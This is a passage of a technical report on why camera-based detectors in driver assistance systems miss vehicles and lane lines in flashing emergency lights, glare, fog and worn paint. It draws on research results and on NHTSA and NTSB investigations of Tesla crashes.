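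The gaps in the example last six or 12 frames, so a rule designed for ordinary flicker could have too short a memory for flashing emergency lights. These frame counts do not apply exactly to *Albireo*, which does not run its detector on every frame. A longer memory would also do less harm with a parked police car than with a moving one, because the parked car stays in the same place on the road.

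*COVTrack++* (2026), a tracking method, instead recovers boxes that score below the threshold if they fit an object the tracker already follows with confidence. This might recover a police car with a score of 0.3, but it would be much harder at 0.03 because detectors produce many worthless boxes with scores that low. Both methods need an object that the tracker has already confirmed, so neither helps when a car first approaches the flashing lights and its tracker never confirms the police car.

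### Removing the flare before detection

Another option is to remove flare from each image before the detector receives it. The researchers tested four published flare-removal methods and their own remedy, Caracetamol, on YouTube footage of emergency vehicles. The table gives the average detection confidence for the vehicles, with results for the four published methods shown as a range.

| Detector | Original images | Flare removal, four methods | Own denoiser only | Retraining only | Denoiser and retraining |
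|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.51 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.44–0.59 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | – | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

None of the four methods raised YOLOv3's average by more than 0.01, and all lowered Faster R-CNN's. Most were also slow. On one graphics card, the fastest took 19 milliseconds per image and the slowest took 167, while a camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for cleaning and detection together.

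Part of the reason lies in what counts as a good repair. Developers often judge a cleaned image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares it with the true clear image pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

In an image of 1280 by 960 pixels, a distant car might cover 20 by 15 pixels and differ from the road by 60 brightness units. If a cleaning method erases the car but restores everything else perfectly, the mean squared error is 300 × 60² / 1,228,800, or 0.88, and the PSNR is 48.7 decibels. The dehazing methods discussed below score between 24 and 28 decibels, so the image would count as an excellent repair by this measure even though the car is missing.

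Small flaws in a repaired image can also disrupt the detector, even when the image looks good to a person. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, measured how strongly the outputs of a dehazing network and of YOLOv8 change when the input changes slightly. The dehazing network's values lay between 1 and 3.5, and the detector's were almost ten times as large. When one network feeds the other, these sensitivities multiply as they do between layers, although a typical flaw may grow much less than the worst case. They found, however, that a slight change in haze shifted nearly half of the detector's features when a dehazing network came first. They therefore train a single backbone for dehazing and detection.

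*TaskGuard* (2026) gives examples of errors that image restoration caused in single images. After a restoration method removed rain from one picture, the detector's label changed from a correct "cow" to a wrong but more confident "horse". In another, restoration produced a ghost car in an empty corner. *TaskGuard* therefore adds a step that decides whether to use each restored image or keep the original.

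Newer flare removers may do better. *FlareX* (2025) includes images where a detector finds bicycles and motorcycles only after flare removal, and *DFDNet* (2025) reports a clear improvement in night-time detection with YOLOv11. But a few successful images do not rule out losses elsewhere, and a comparison with the results in the table would require average scores over many emergency scenes.

### How Caracetamol works

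Caracetamol runs the original detector on each untouched frame. It also uses a denoiser to remove the traces of the flasher from a copy of the frame, then runs a retrained copy of the detector on the result. It combines both sets of detections, so it keeps everything the original detector found.

To retrain the detector, the researchers needed many night images with emergency flashers, which existing datasets lack, so they added red or blue light at random positions to about 27,500 night images from BDD-100K. They took the denoiser from a network trained to remove flashes from images and add them back.

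For YOLOv3, retraining and the denoiser together raised the lowest score from 0.18 to 0.59 and the share of scores above 0.5 from 51% to 100%. Neither step achieved this alone. For Faster R-CNN, nearly all of the gain came from retraining, and the denoiser added 0.01. SSD got worse with retraining alone and improved only modestly with both steps.

The average does not show that YOLOv3's share of scores above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7% on the new path. A system with a strict threshold would therefore depend mostly on the original detector, which still has the old problem. The measurements also cover only confidence in real vehicles, not the number of ghosts, which matters because the combination passes on the false detections of both paths. The reported processing time of 26 milliseconds for YOLOv3 equals one pass of the denoiser and one of the detector, so it leaves out the second detector unless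 that runs in parallel on other hardware.

### Side effects of dehazing

Flashing emergency lights pose a special problem for any image-cleaning step because the scene alternates between strong flare and almost none. The step must remove the flare without degrading the frames that have little of it, and research on fog suggests that this is difficult.

*From Fog to Failure* (Kumar and Chadha, 2025) tests a selective dehazing method. A small detector first marks regions likely to contain objects, a dehazing network then cleans the image with emphasis on those regions, and a larger detector makes the final decision. The paper uses mean average precision to compare this method with the larger detector alone and with AOD-Net, a simpler network that dehazes the whole image.

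| Method | Clear images | Artificial fog | Real haze from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x alone | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv5x | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Selective dehazing, then YOLOv5x | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Selective dehazing gave the best result in artificial fog but made detection worse on clear images. Kumar and Chadha suspect that the network distorts clear images because it trained mostly on foggy ones. They suggest estimating the amount of haze first and dehazing only when there is enough of it. This would not solve the problem in the last column, where the images were hazy and the detector still did best without dehazing. Both dehazing networks had trained on the same kind of artificial fog as in the middle column, and their advantage disappeared on haze from other sources.

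The results also show that PSNR is a poor predictor of detection performance. On another set of unfamiliar hazy images, the selective network's output had a higher PSNR than AOD-Net's (25.8 against 24.1 decibels), but YOLOv5x scored lower on it (0.57 against 0.63).

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, reached the same conclusion under more controlled conditions. They recorded 666 scenes in the CARLA simulator, each in clear air and in three densities of fog. PSNR was a poor predictor of whether a dehazing method would help detection, and detectors trained directly on foggy images did better than detectors given dehazed images. Faster R-CNN's results with the flashers fit this pattern, improving with retraining but not with image cleaning.

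### The possible link to 16 Tesla crashes

None of the detectors in the PaniCar experiments is known to run in a car. Feldman and colleagues had footage from a Tesla's camera but no access to Tesla's software, and they did not study radar, which many of the cars in the 16 crashes also used. They say on their project page that they do not know whether the effect caused the crashes.

Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, suspected the lights from the start. He told WIRED, in a report reprinted by Ben-Gurion University as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, that the type of vehicle could not be the cause because ambulances, police cars and fire trucks differ in shape and size. But the vehicles were also all stationary at scenes on fast roads, where driver assistance systems are designed for moving traffic. In the same report, a spokesperson for the US regulator,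 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said the agency knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded properly when emergency lights were flashing. She did not name the systems or give a cause.

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 with 11 crashes. Most happened after dark, at scenes with emergency lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board or road cones (NHTSA, 2021). The agency later added six crashes and removed one in which the struck vehicle stood outside the traffic lanes with no lights on. Some of the remaining 16 involved road maintenance trucks instead of emergency vehicles.

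The best-documented case is a crash in Montgomery County, Texas, in February 2021, in which a Tesla Model X hit stationary police vehicles at 87 km/h and injured five officers. The Wall Street Journal obtained the car's video and part of its logs, and a transcript of its 2023 video report is available on VoiceTube. Earlier in the drive, the car had recognised other vehicles about 110 and 64 metres ahead, but it registered the police vehicles only 34 metres and 2.5 seconds before impact. (These two figures seem inconsistent, since a car travelling at 87 km/h covers 34 metres in 1.4 seconds.) Experts who watched the footage thought the flashing lights had produced a hazy image that the software did not recognise as a stationary vehicle. They also said that radar has difficulty telling stationary obstacles apart, so the car had to rely mainly on its cameras.

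That account is consistent with PaniCar, but the logs do not contain the confidence scores needed to confirm it. The driver, whom police reports describe as drunk, also played a part. The logs show that in 45 minutes he responded to 150 reminders to keep his hands on the wheel, which met the system's standard for paying attention.

In September 2021, Tesla sent out an update intended to detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, warn the driver and adjust the car's speed. The update treats the flashing itself as a sign of danger, so the car need not recognise the vehicle behind the glare. NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla which incidents had led to the update, whether the update would have changed the outcome of the known crashes and whether the company planned a recall. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, one of the crashes under investigation happened after the update, but this does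 not show whether the new function was active in that car.

NHTSA's (2022) analysis of the 16 crashes shifted attention from the camera to the driver. It found that, where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel. The collision warning sounded just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

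A flasher at 1.3 Hz completes about ten cycles in eight seconds. In the worked example, flicker either delayed confirmation by less than one cycle or prevented it entirely, so a few gaps in detection would not explain such long inaction. The lights could still have been the cause if the detectors failed over most of the approach, or if the software required more consecutive detections than the flashes allowed. The late warnings show that many of the cars eventually detected something, but they are also consistent with a system that discounted stationary objects until the last moment, with or without flashing lights.

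By the end of its investigation in April 2024, NHTSA had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Only a small share of these happened at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that 109 of the crashes had enough data to estimate when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. In 59 of those, the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of 135 incidents, drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

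NHTSA (2024) concluded that Autopilot combined extensive control of the car with weak measures to keep the driver's attention, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The agency accepted that Autopilot had encountered situations it could not detect or respond to, but its closing documents do not cover how flashing lights affected the cameras, so its conclusion neither confirms nor rules out PaniCar. An attentive driver could have prevented many of these crashes regardless of what went wrong in the detector.

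Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 was based on the same reasoning. According to NHTSA, the remedy was meant to make driver warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were active. In April 2024 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

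## Two fatal crashes involving a white trailer and a worn lane line

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation covered hundreds of crashes but revealed little about what the cameras had recorded in any one of them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate US agency, studies individual crashes in far more detail. Two of its reports concern drivers who died in Teslas on Autopilot after the software failed to deal with something a person could easily see: a white trailer in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and a worn lane line in Mountain View, California, in 2018. Tesla has long since replaced the software that both cars were running.

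### A truck across the road at Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a divided highway when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 119 km/h, 14 km/h over the speed limit, and passed underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed the Tesla's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) estimates that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

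The Tesla driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The cruise control had registered a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the last 95 seconds. Collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on but did not activate, and the log contains no sign that any part of the system detected the truck. The images investigators recovered from the car's camera came from an earlier, unrelated event, so they do not show how the trailer appeared on camera.

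The NTSB listed the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against.

### The bright-sky explanation

The idea that the camera missed an edge comes from Tesla, which wrote in a June 2016 blog post that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. This would be a missing response, because there is hardly any edge to detect between white and near-white.

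The conditions at the scene give this account limited support. The sun was high and behind the car, so it did not shine into the lens, and a witness reported no problem with glare. A sunlit white trailer could still have been about as bright as the sky, but only its upper part had sky behind it. The trailer's lower edge was roughly a metre above the road, lower than a camera mounted at the top of the windscreen. The road also ran downhill to the junction, which put the approaching camera higher still. The lower edge therefore had road or ground behind it and probably contrasted usably with that background.

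The NTSB did not adopt Tesla's explanation. It found that the car's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". Collision warning and emergency braking were meant for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. The cruise control could also trigger emergency braking for an object that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too. Even a perfect outline of the trailer would not have been enough to trigger braking without a matching radar detection.

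This limit was normal at the time. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking in cars up to model year 2016 was designed for crossing traffic. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. NHTSA found no defect because the systems had performed as designed.

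A later crash also suggests that the bright sky was not essential. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 109 km/h hit the side of a trailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that Autopilot was engaged and that the driver died. Again the car neither warned nor braked. The crash happened at 6:17 a.m., about 25 minutes before sunrise, when the light was very different from that of a Florida afternoon.

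In ISO's terms, the functional insufficiency at Williston lay at least partly in the specification. Weak edges may have made the trailer harder to detect, but stronger edges would probably not have prevented the crash, because the system was not designed to brake for crossing trucks.

### How a lane finder turns paint into a path

The Mountain View crash involved lane following, which requires the network to find thin strips of paint instead of whole objects. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a line 20 cm wide is 10 pixels across at 20 metres and two at 100 metres. The two sides of each strip produce opposite edge responses close together, which the next layer can combine into one.

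Wear weakens both edges. If fresh paint has a brightness of 200 and asphalt 90, the brightness difference at the edge is 110. Where three quarters of the paint has worn off, a pixel showing a distant part of the line mixes paint and asphalt, and its brightness is about 118. The difference falls to 28, which is below the cut-off of 50 in the van example.

Lane finders compensate by using context. People label the training images by drawing each line straight through gaps, worn stretches and places where a car hides it, so the network learns to continue a line where there is little paint. In one common design, the network gives every position *x* along an image row a score *s* for how likely the lane boundary is to be there. It then converts the scores into weights *p* that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average as the boundary:

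*p*ᵢ = e^*s*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*s*ⱼ

boundary = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

The software fits a smooth curve through the results from all rows, does the same for the other side of the lane and steers along the middle.

Suppose the true left boundary is worn and scores 1, a clearer line 0.6 metres further left scores 2, and all other positions score low enough to ignore. The weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the network places the boundary 0.44 metres too far left, which moves the middle of the lane left by 0.22 metres. A design that picks the highest-scoring line would move the boundary by the full 0.6 metres and the middle of the lane by 0.3 metres. In both cases the network outputs a smooth, plausible lane, so the error can't be detected from the lane's shape.

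### Into the gore at Mountain View

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 with an exit lane to its left. Where the exit lane separates from the highway, the solid line between them splits into two lines that enclose a gore, a paved wedge closed to traffic. It was 192 metres long and widened to 5.3 metres at a concrete barrier with a crash cushion in front of it. The gore's right-hand line, which was also the left boundary of the Tesla's lane, had faded over the first half of the gore and was much harder to see than the left-hand line.

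The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the car's approach to the collision from its log, which recorded data once a second.

| Time before impact | Distance to crash cushion | Speed | Distance to car ahead | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 s | 286 m | 106 km/h | 26 m | Tesla follows another car |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | 103 km/h | 25 m | Autopilot turns the steering wheel 5.6° left |
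| 4.9 s | 142 m | 102 km/h | 25 m | Steering wheel is almost straight again |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | 100 km/h | none detected | Tesla is in the middle of the gore and starts to accelerate |
| 1.9 s | 58 m | 105 km/h | none detected | Tesla continues to accelerate |
| 0 s | 0 m | 114 km/h | – | Impact |

Autopilot could use the vehicle ahead as well as the lane markings to steer. A dashcam in another vehicle showed that the car in front stayed in the correct lane, so following it would have kept the Tesla on course. The lane error instead took the Tesla into the gore, where its cruise control no longer detected that car, wrongly treated the way ahead as clear, and accelerated towards the set speed of 121 km/h.

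The car's position hints at what the software took to be its lane. If the gore widened evenly, it was about 2.2 metres wide at 114 metres from the crash cushion. For a lane 3.6 metres wide, three paths are possible.

| Lines taken as the lane's boundaries | Middle of the path |
|---|---|
| Faded line and the lane's right-hand line (correct) | 1.8 m to the right of the faded line |
| Clear line and the lane's right-hand line | 0.7 m to the right of the faded line |
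| Clear line and faded line | 1.1 m to the left of the faded line |

Only the third path runs down the middle of the gore, where the Tesla was. The clear line may first have led the software to steer left, and the software may then have mistaken the gore for a lane. This is only a geometric estimate, and the car may also have drifted past the path it was aiming for. The NTSB's published data include speed, steering and the distance to the car ahead, but not the lane lines that the software detected.

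Comparing each frame with the previous one would hardly have helped, because the two lines moved apart by only one metre every 36 metres. At 103 km/h and 30 frames per second, a boundary that followed the wrong line would have shifted by less than three centimetres per frame, which looks like a gentle bend.

### Paint, sun and earlier swerves

Tesla's engineers told investigators that Autopilot had probably lost its prediction of the lane line briefly, identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The NTSB concluded that the exact reason for the steering error was unknown, but attributed it more broadly to limitations in the vision software's ability to keep the car in the correct lane.

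The sun was another possible cause. It was 26.5 degrees above the horizon and about 6 degrees to the left of the camera's direction of view. Investigators who drove the route a few days later, at about the same time of day, saw only minor glare and could easily see the lines. The NTSB acknowledged that this did not establish how the light had affected the camera, which can fail to detect an edge that a person still sees.

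Earlier swerves suggest that the sun was not the main cause. The driver had told family and a friend that Autopilot repeatedly steered towards this gore. The log recorded two similar swerves on the way to work, on 27 February and 19 March, which the driver corrected within two seconds. The clocks went forward between those dates, and when the first swerve occurred, between 9 and 10 a.m., the sun was to the right of the road's direction instead of the left. The car received new software on 12 March. A similar error in different light and apparently under different software suggests that the road itself was the cause. However, the log had no location data, and the NTSB could only say that both swerves appeared to be near the gore.

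Drivers without Autopilot also had trouble there. Vehicles had hit the crash cushion at least five times in the three years before the Tesla did, and the cushion needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left-hand exit in the district. The layout may have confused human drivers too, although the crash records do not show how many of the drivers who crashed had misread the lines.

The NTSB did not name the faded line in its probable cause. Separately, it concluded that the lack of diagonal stripes inside the gore had probably not contributed to the crash. Tesla had said that such stripes would not have changed the behaviour of the software then in the car, though they might help newer versions. California's transport department later repainted the lines and added stripes.

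### Why nothing stopped the car

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Autopilot "steering the sport utility vehicle into a highway gore area due to system limitations", together with the driver's failure to respond. It attributed that failure to overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, probably by a game on a mobile phone. It also named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

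The driver still had time to stop when the Tesla was in the middle of the gore. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 90 metres, and the crash cushion was 114 metres away. The driver had prevented the two earlier swerves, and both the car's log and the steering correction indicated hands on the wheel those times. This time, Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds but gave no warning, because it allowed three minutes without them on such a road.

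Emergency braking did not act as a second safeguard either. Like the system at Williston, it was designed to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions. NHTSA's tests at the time used only vehicle targets and speeds up to 72 km/h.

The crash cushion was already crushed because a Toyota Prius had hit it 11 days earlier at more than 120 km/h. The Prius driver survived. The highway patrol did not report the damage, and the transport department had not replaced the cushion by the time the Tesla crashed. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

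Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot's steering where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous", but drivers could switch it on wherever it detected markings, including when it detected a clear but wrong line. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where to use it.

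### The software that came afterwards

On 14 March, nine days before the Tesla crashed, the company released an update with a new vision system meant to recognise faded lane markings better. It tried 13 times to send the update to the car, but the wireless connection was too poor. The NTSB could not establish whether the update would have prevented the crash.

In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate warning for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects an unusual lane line or finds neither a valid line nor a vehicle to follow. This would help when a line disappears, but less when the software detects the wrong line with high confidence and follows it.

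The same update introduced a form of braking that does not depend on classifying the obstacle. The car uses its cameras to estimate how far the free space ahead extends, and it warns the driver and brakes hard when it approaches the end of that space. It can react up to 2.5 seconds before a collision, which is 79 metres at the Tesla's impact speed. Stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² would take 63 metres. Tesla nevertheless described the function mainly as a way to warn drivers and make crashes less severe, not as a way to prevent every crash at highway speed.

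Tesla later removed radar from its cars and moved its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, to end-to-end networks. These networks don't have to produce an explicit lane boundary, so investigators may have none to inspect. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that there are no requirements to record how automated driving systems operate.

Cars using other manufacturers' systems have also been in fatal crashes. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* describes one in Philadelphia in March 2024, when a car using partial automation hit a stopped vehicle. The agency examined the driver's alcohol impairment, deficiencies in how Ford implemented the system, the limits of driver monitoring and the lack of federal requirements for recording data.

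## The US investigation of Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The cars that crashed at Williston and Mountain View ran older software and still had radar. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision using cameras alone. The agency wants to know why the cars did not detect that their camera view had become poor. This function, called degradation detection, checks whether the view is good enough and, if it is not, warns the driver or hands over control.

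### From four crashes to 3.2 million cars

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. The agency asked whether Full Self-Driving (FSD) could detect poor visibility and respond properly, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed in the software.

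On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail. The number of crashes had risen to nine, with one person dead and one injured. NHTSA had also narrowed the suspected defect from a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, as it was described in 2024, to a failure of degradation detection to recognise the problem and warn the driver.

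NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closes the preliminary stage of the investigation and reports its findings. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, though NHTSA does not say how many. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and gave no alert or gave one too late for the driver to react.

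The document that opens the engineering analysis has the same title. In it, NHTSA extends the inquiry to 3,203,754 cars and adds six recent incidents to examine. The agency questions both the original degradation detection, which Tesla introduced in mid-2021 when it began to abandon radar, and a later update. Tesla started work on the update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency and seven months after the crash.

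Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them.

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla also receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communication system, so its records may omit some of the worst crashes. A crash rate cannot be calculated from nine crashes and 3.2 million cars alone, because it would require the distance that the cars drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust.

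### What a camera check can measure

The simplest checks measure the image itself. Fog lowers contrast, strong glare leaves patches of identical saturated pixels, and mud on the lens stays in the same part of the image while the road moves past. Each sign can also have a harmless cause. A plain tunnel wall has little contrast, for example, and a bright sky can saturate pixels without hiding anything on the road.

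Fog is also hard to judge from the picture as a whole because it removes contrast gradually with distance. If visibility *V* is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, the share left at distance *d* is approximately

e^(−3*d*/*V*)

With a visibility of 150 metres, 82% of the contrast remains at 10 metres and 14% at 100 metres. The size of the van's edge falls from 140 in clear air to 19 at 100 metres. It exceeds the filter's cut-off of 50 only when the car is about 51 metres away, but a driver needs about 90 metres to stop from 100 km/h. The nearby lane lines still look almost normal, so the car may follow its lane perfectly while driving too fast to stop for obstacles once its camera can detect them.

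A useful check would therefore estimate how far the camera can see and compare this with the stopping distance. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

### Why the confidence score is a poor warning

A system might instead monitor the detector's confidence scores, but these say little about objects that it misses. Many detectors add up the evidence for an object at each position, add a learned constant, and convert the sum into a score:

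score = 1 / (1 + e^−(evidence + constant))

Most positions in the training images contain no object, so the constant is usually well below zero. With a constant of −4.6, a position with no evidence of an object scores 0.01. If the evidence from the van is 6, the score is 0.80. If fog halves that evidence, the score falls to 0.17. If fog removes all of it, the score is 0.01, the same as for a clear view of an empty road, and the detector has no separate output to show that the view was too poor to judge.

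### Measuring the distance from a clear image

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) propose that the backbone's features may provide a better signal. They add a small monitoring network to an existing detector without changing the detector. The monitor condenses features from several layers of the backbone into a vector, *z*, which it scales to a length of 1.

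Training makes the monitor respond to the damage in an image rather than its content. The researchers take two different photographs, such as a street and a kitchen, and apply the same sequence of blur, noise or compression to both. Training moves the monitor's lists for these two images closer together and moves the lists for images with different damage further apart. To make the task harder, the researchers also shrink and re-enlarge damaged images, so the monitor must learn to distinguish slightly different losses of detail. The resulting arrangement of images by type and severity of damage is called the degradation manifold.

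The average list for clean photographs, *μ*, serves as the reference point. For a new image, the monitor calculates

degradation score = 1 − *z* · *μ*

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. An image whose list points in the same direction as the reference scores 0. At an angle of 60 degrees it scores 0.5. The system gives a warning when the score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets by choosing how many false alarms on clean images are acceptable.

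Becker and colleagues tested the monitor on everyday photographs with different kinds of damage from those in training. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a random damaged image scores worse than a random clean one; guessing would give 50.

| Method | Mild damage | Medium damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores of a separate detector | 53 | 62 | 78 |
| BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score | 75 | 79 | 83 |
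| Distance from clean features, last backbone layer | 54 | 57 | 65 |
| Distance from clean features, six layers | 64 | 75 | 80 |
| Classifier trained to separate clean from damaged images | 85 | 86 | 90 |
| Degradation manifold | 89 | 90 | 97 |

The third and fourth rows use the detector's features without training on damage. The last layer barely separates clean from damaged images, while a combination that includes earlier layers does much better. Pathak and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their plots, and these results quantify it. Much of the evidence of damage has disappeared by the end of the backbone, which helps explain why a detector's output gives so little warning.

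The method did less well with changes in brightness, which matter most for glare. In one series of tests, the monitor could not distinguish brightened images from clean ones at the first three of five levels (scores of 48 to 49), and it still missed darkening at the fourth (51). In a second series, which brightened images differently, the score rose steadily from 55 to 99. Neither series included lens flare.

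Some of these misses may be harmless, because slight brightening may not prevent detection. Becker and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.85, across 120 combinations of damage and severity, between how easily the monitor recognised the damage and how much accuracy the detector lost. But the monitor cannot predict whether the detector will fail on a particular image.

Real weather was also harder for the monitor than most artificial damage. For dense fog, it scored 77 on one collection of driving images and 91 on another. Adding artificial weather to its training raised these scores to 82 and 97, and raised the score for light snow from 51 to 81. The researchers had removed ambiguous rain images from two of the collections by hand, so a car would meet more borderline cases than these tests contained.

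### Late warnings and false alarms

How often a car would warn its driver depends on the threshold, so the percentages above do not show it. The table gives estimates for a camera that records 30 frames per second. The estimates are based on the manifold's results for mild and severe damage and on the assumption that the scores of clean and damaged images follow bell curves of equal width.

| Clean frames that trigger an alarm | Such frames per hour of clear driving | Mildly damaged frames detected | Severely damaged frames detected |
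|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,800 | 67% | 92% |
| 1% | 1,080 | 27% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 8% | 34% |

If the car reacts to single frames, even the strictest threshold produces more than 100 false alarms an hour, and it misses two thirds of the severely damaged frames. Waiting until most frames within a second look poor would remove isolated errors, but at 110 km/h the car travels 31 metres in that second, and the driver still has to notice the warning, look up and brake. Waiting also helps little when something that causes false alarms stays in view, such as a long plain wall. Becker and colleagues judged each frame separately, so their results do not show how much video could improve a monitor.

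Developers can also make false alarms less annoying by making the alert less noticeable. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking at the road or a phone can miss a silent yellow message more easily than a red one with a sound. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected drivers' reactions.

### Braking with nothing ahead

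The agency has also investigated the opposite error, in which a Tesla slows down for no visible reason. The inquiry began in February 2022 with 354 complaints and covered an estimated 416,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). When the agency closed it on 29 June 2026, it counted about 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates, among some 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022.

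In the typical case described in NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the car slowed by 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds at highway speed while Autopilot, FSD or cruise control was on. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. A shadow can create an edge in the image where there is no obstacle, so a network could mistake it for one. The complaints cannot show that this happened, and the agency did not publish any detector output.

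Some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This is limited evidence that radar had been preventing false braking, because the software changed at the same time. Tesla released updates to address false braking in February and March 2022. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, although complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity.

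NHTSA closed the inquiry because it had found no collisions and considered the demonstrated hazard low. The cars stayed in their lanes, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to end the braking. If a car loses 24 km/h over two seconds, a following driver who does not react gets about seven metres closer. At 110 km/h, that is a small part of a two-second gap (61 metres) but almost half of a half-second gap (15 metres). The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

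The two inquiries also differ in how the evidence arises, because a driver notices needless braking and can complain about it, but may never learn that the car failed to recognise fog unless a crash follows. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for the visibility analysis. A manufacturer responding only to complaints would therefore have reason to reduce false alarms even if misses increased. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to report every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and any accompanying increase in missed objects.

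### Tesla's photon-counting claim

According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera degradation that glare causes. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had introduced it or which cars had it.

The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a finished picture. A raw reading can have thousands of brightness levels, compared with 256 in an ordinary picture. If the raw values reach the network unclipped, the van's edge keeps its full size of 140 even with 150 units of stray light. The change could therefore improve performance in glare.

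The network could not remove glare entirely, because a pixel that is already full records no further light. Photons also arrive at random, so a pixel's count typically varies by its square root. Suppose a van sends 200 photons to one pixel and a hedge sends 60 to the next. The difference is 140, with noise of √(200 + 60), or 16. If glare adds 10,000 photons to each pixel, the difference is still 140, but the noise rises to √(10,200 + 10,060), or 142. The network can recover the edge of a nearby van by averaging many pixels along it, but a distant van provides few pixels to average.

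Raw readings would help even less in fog and dust, which scatter light from the van before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and an assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

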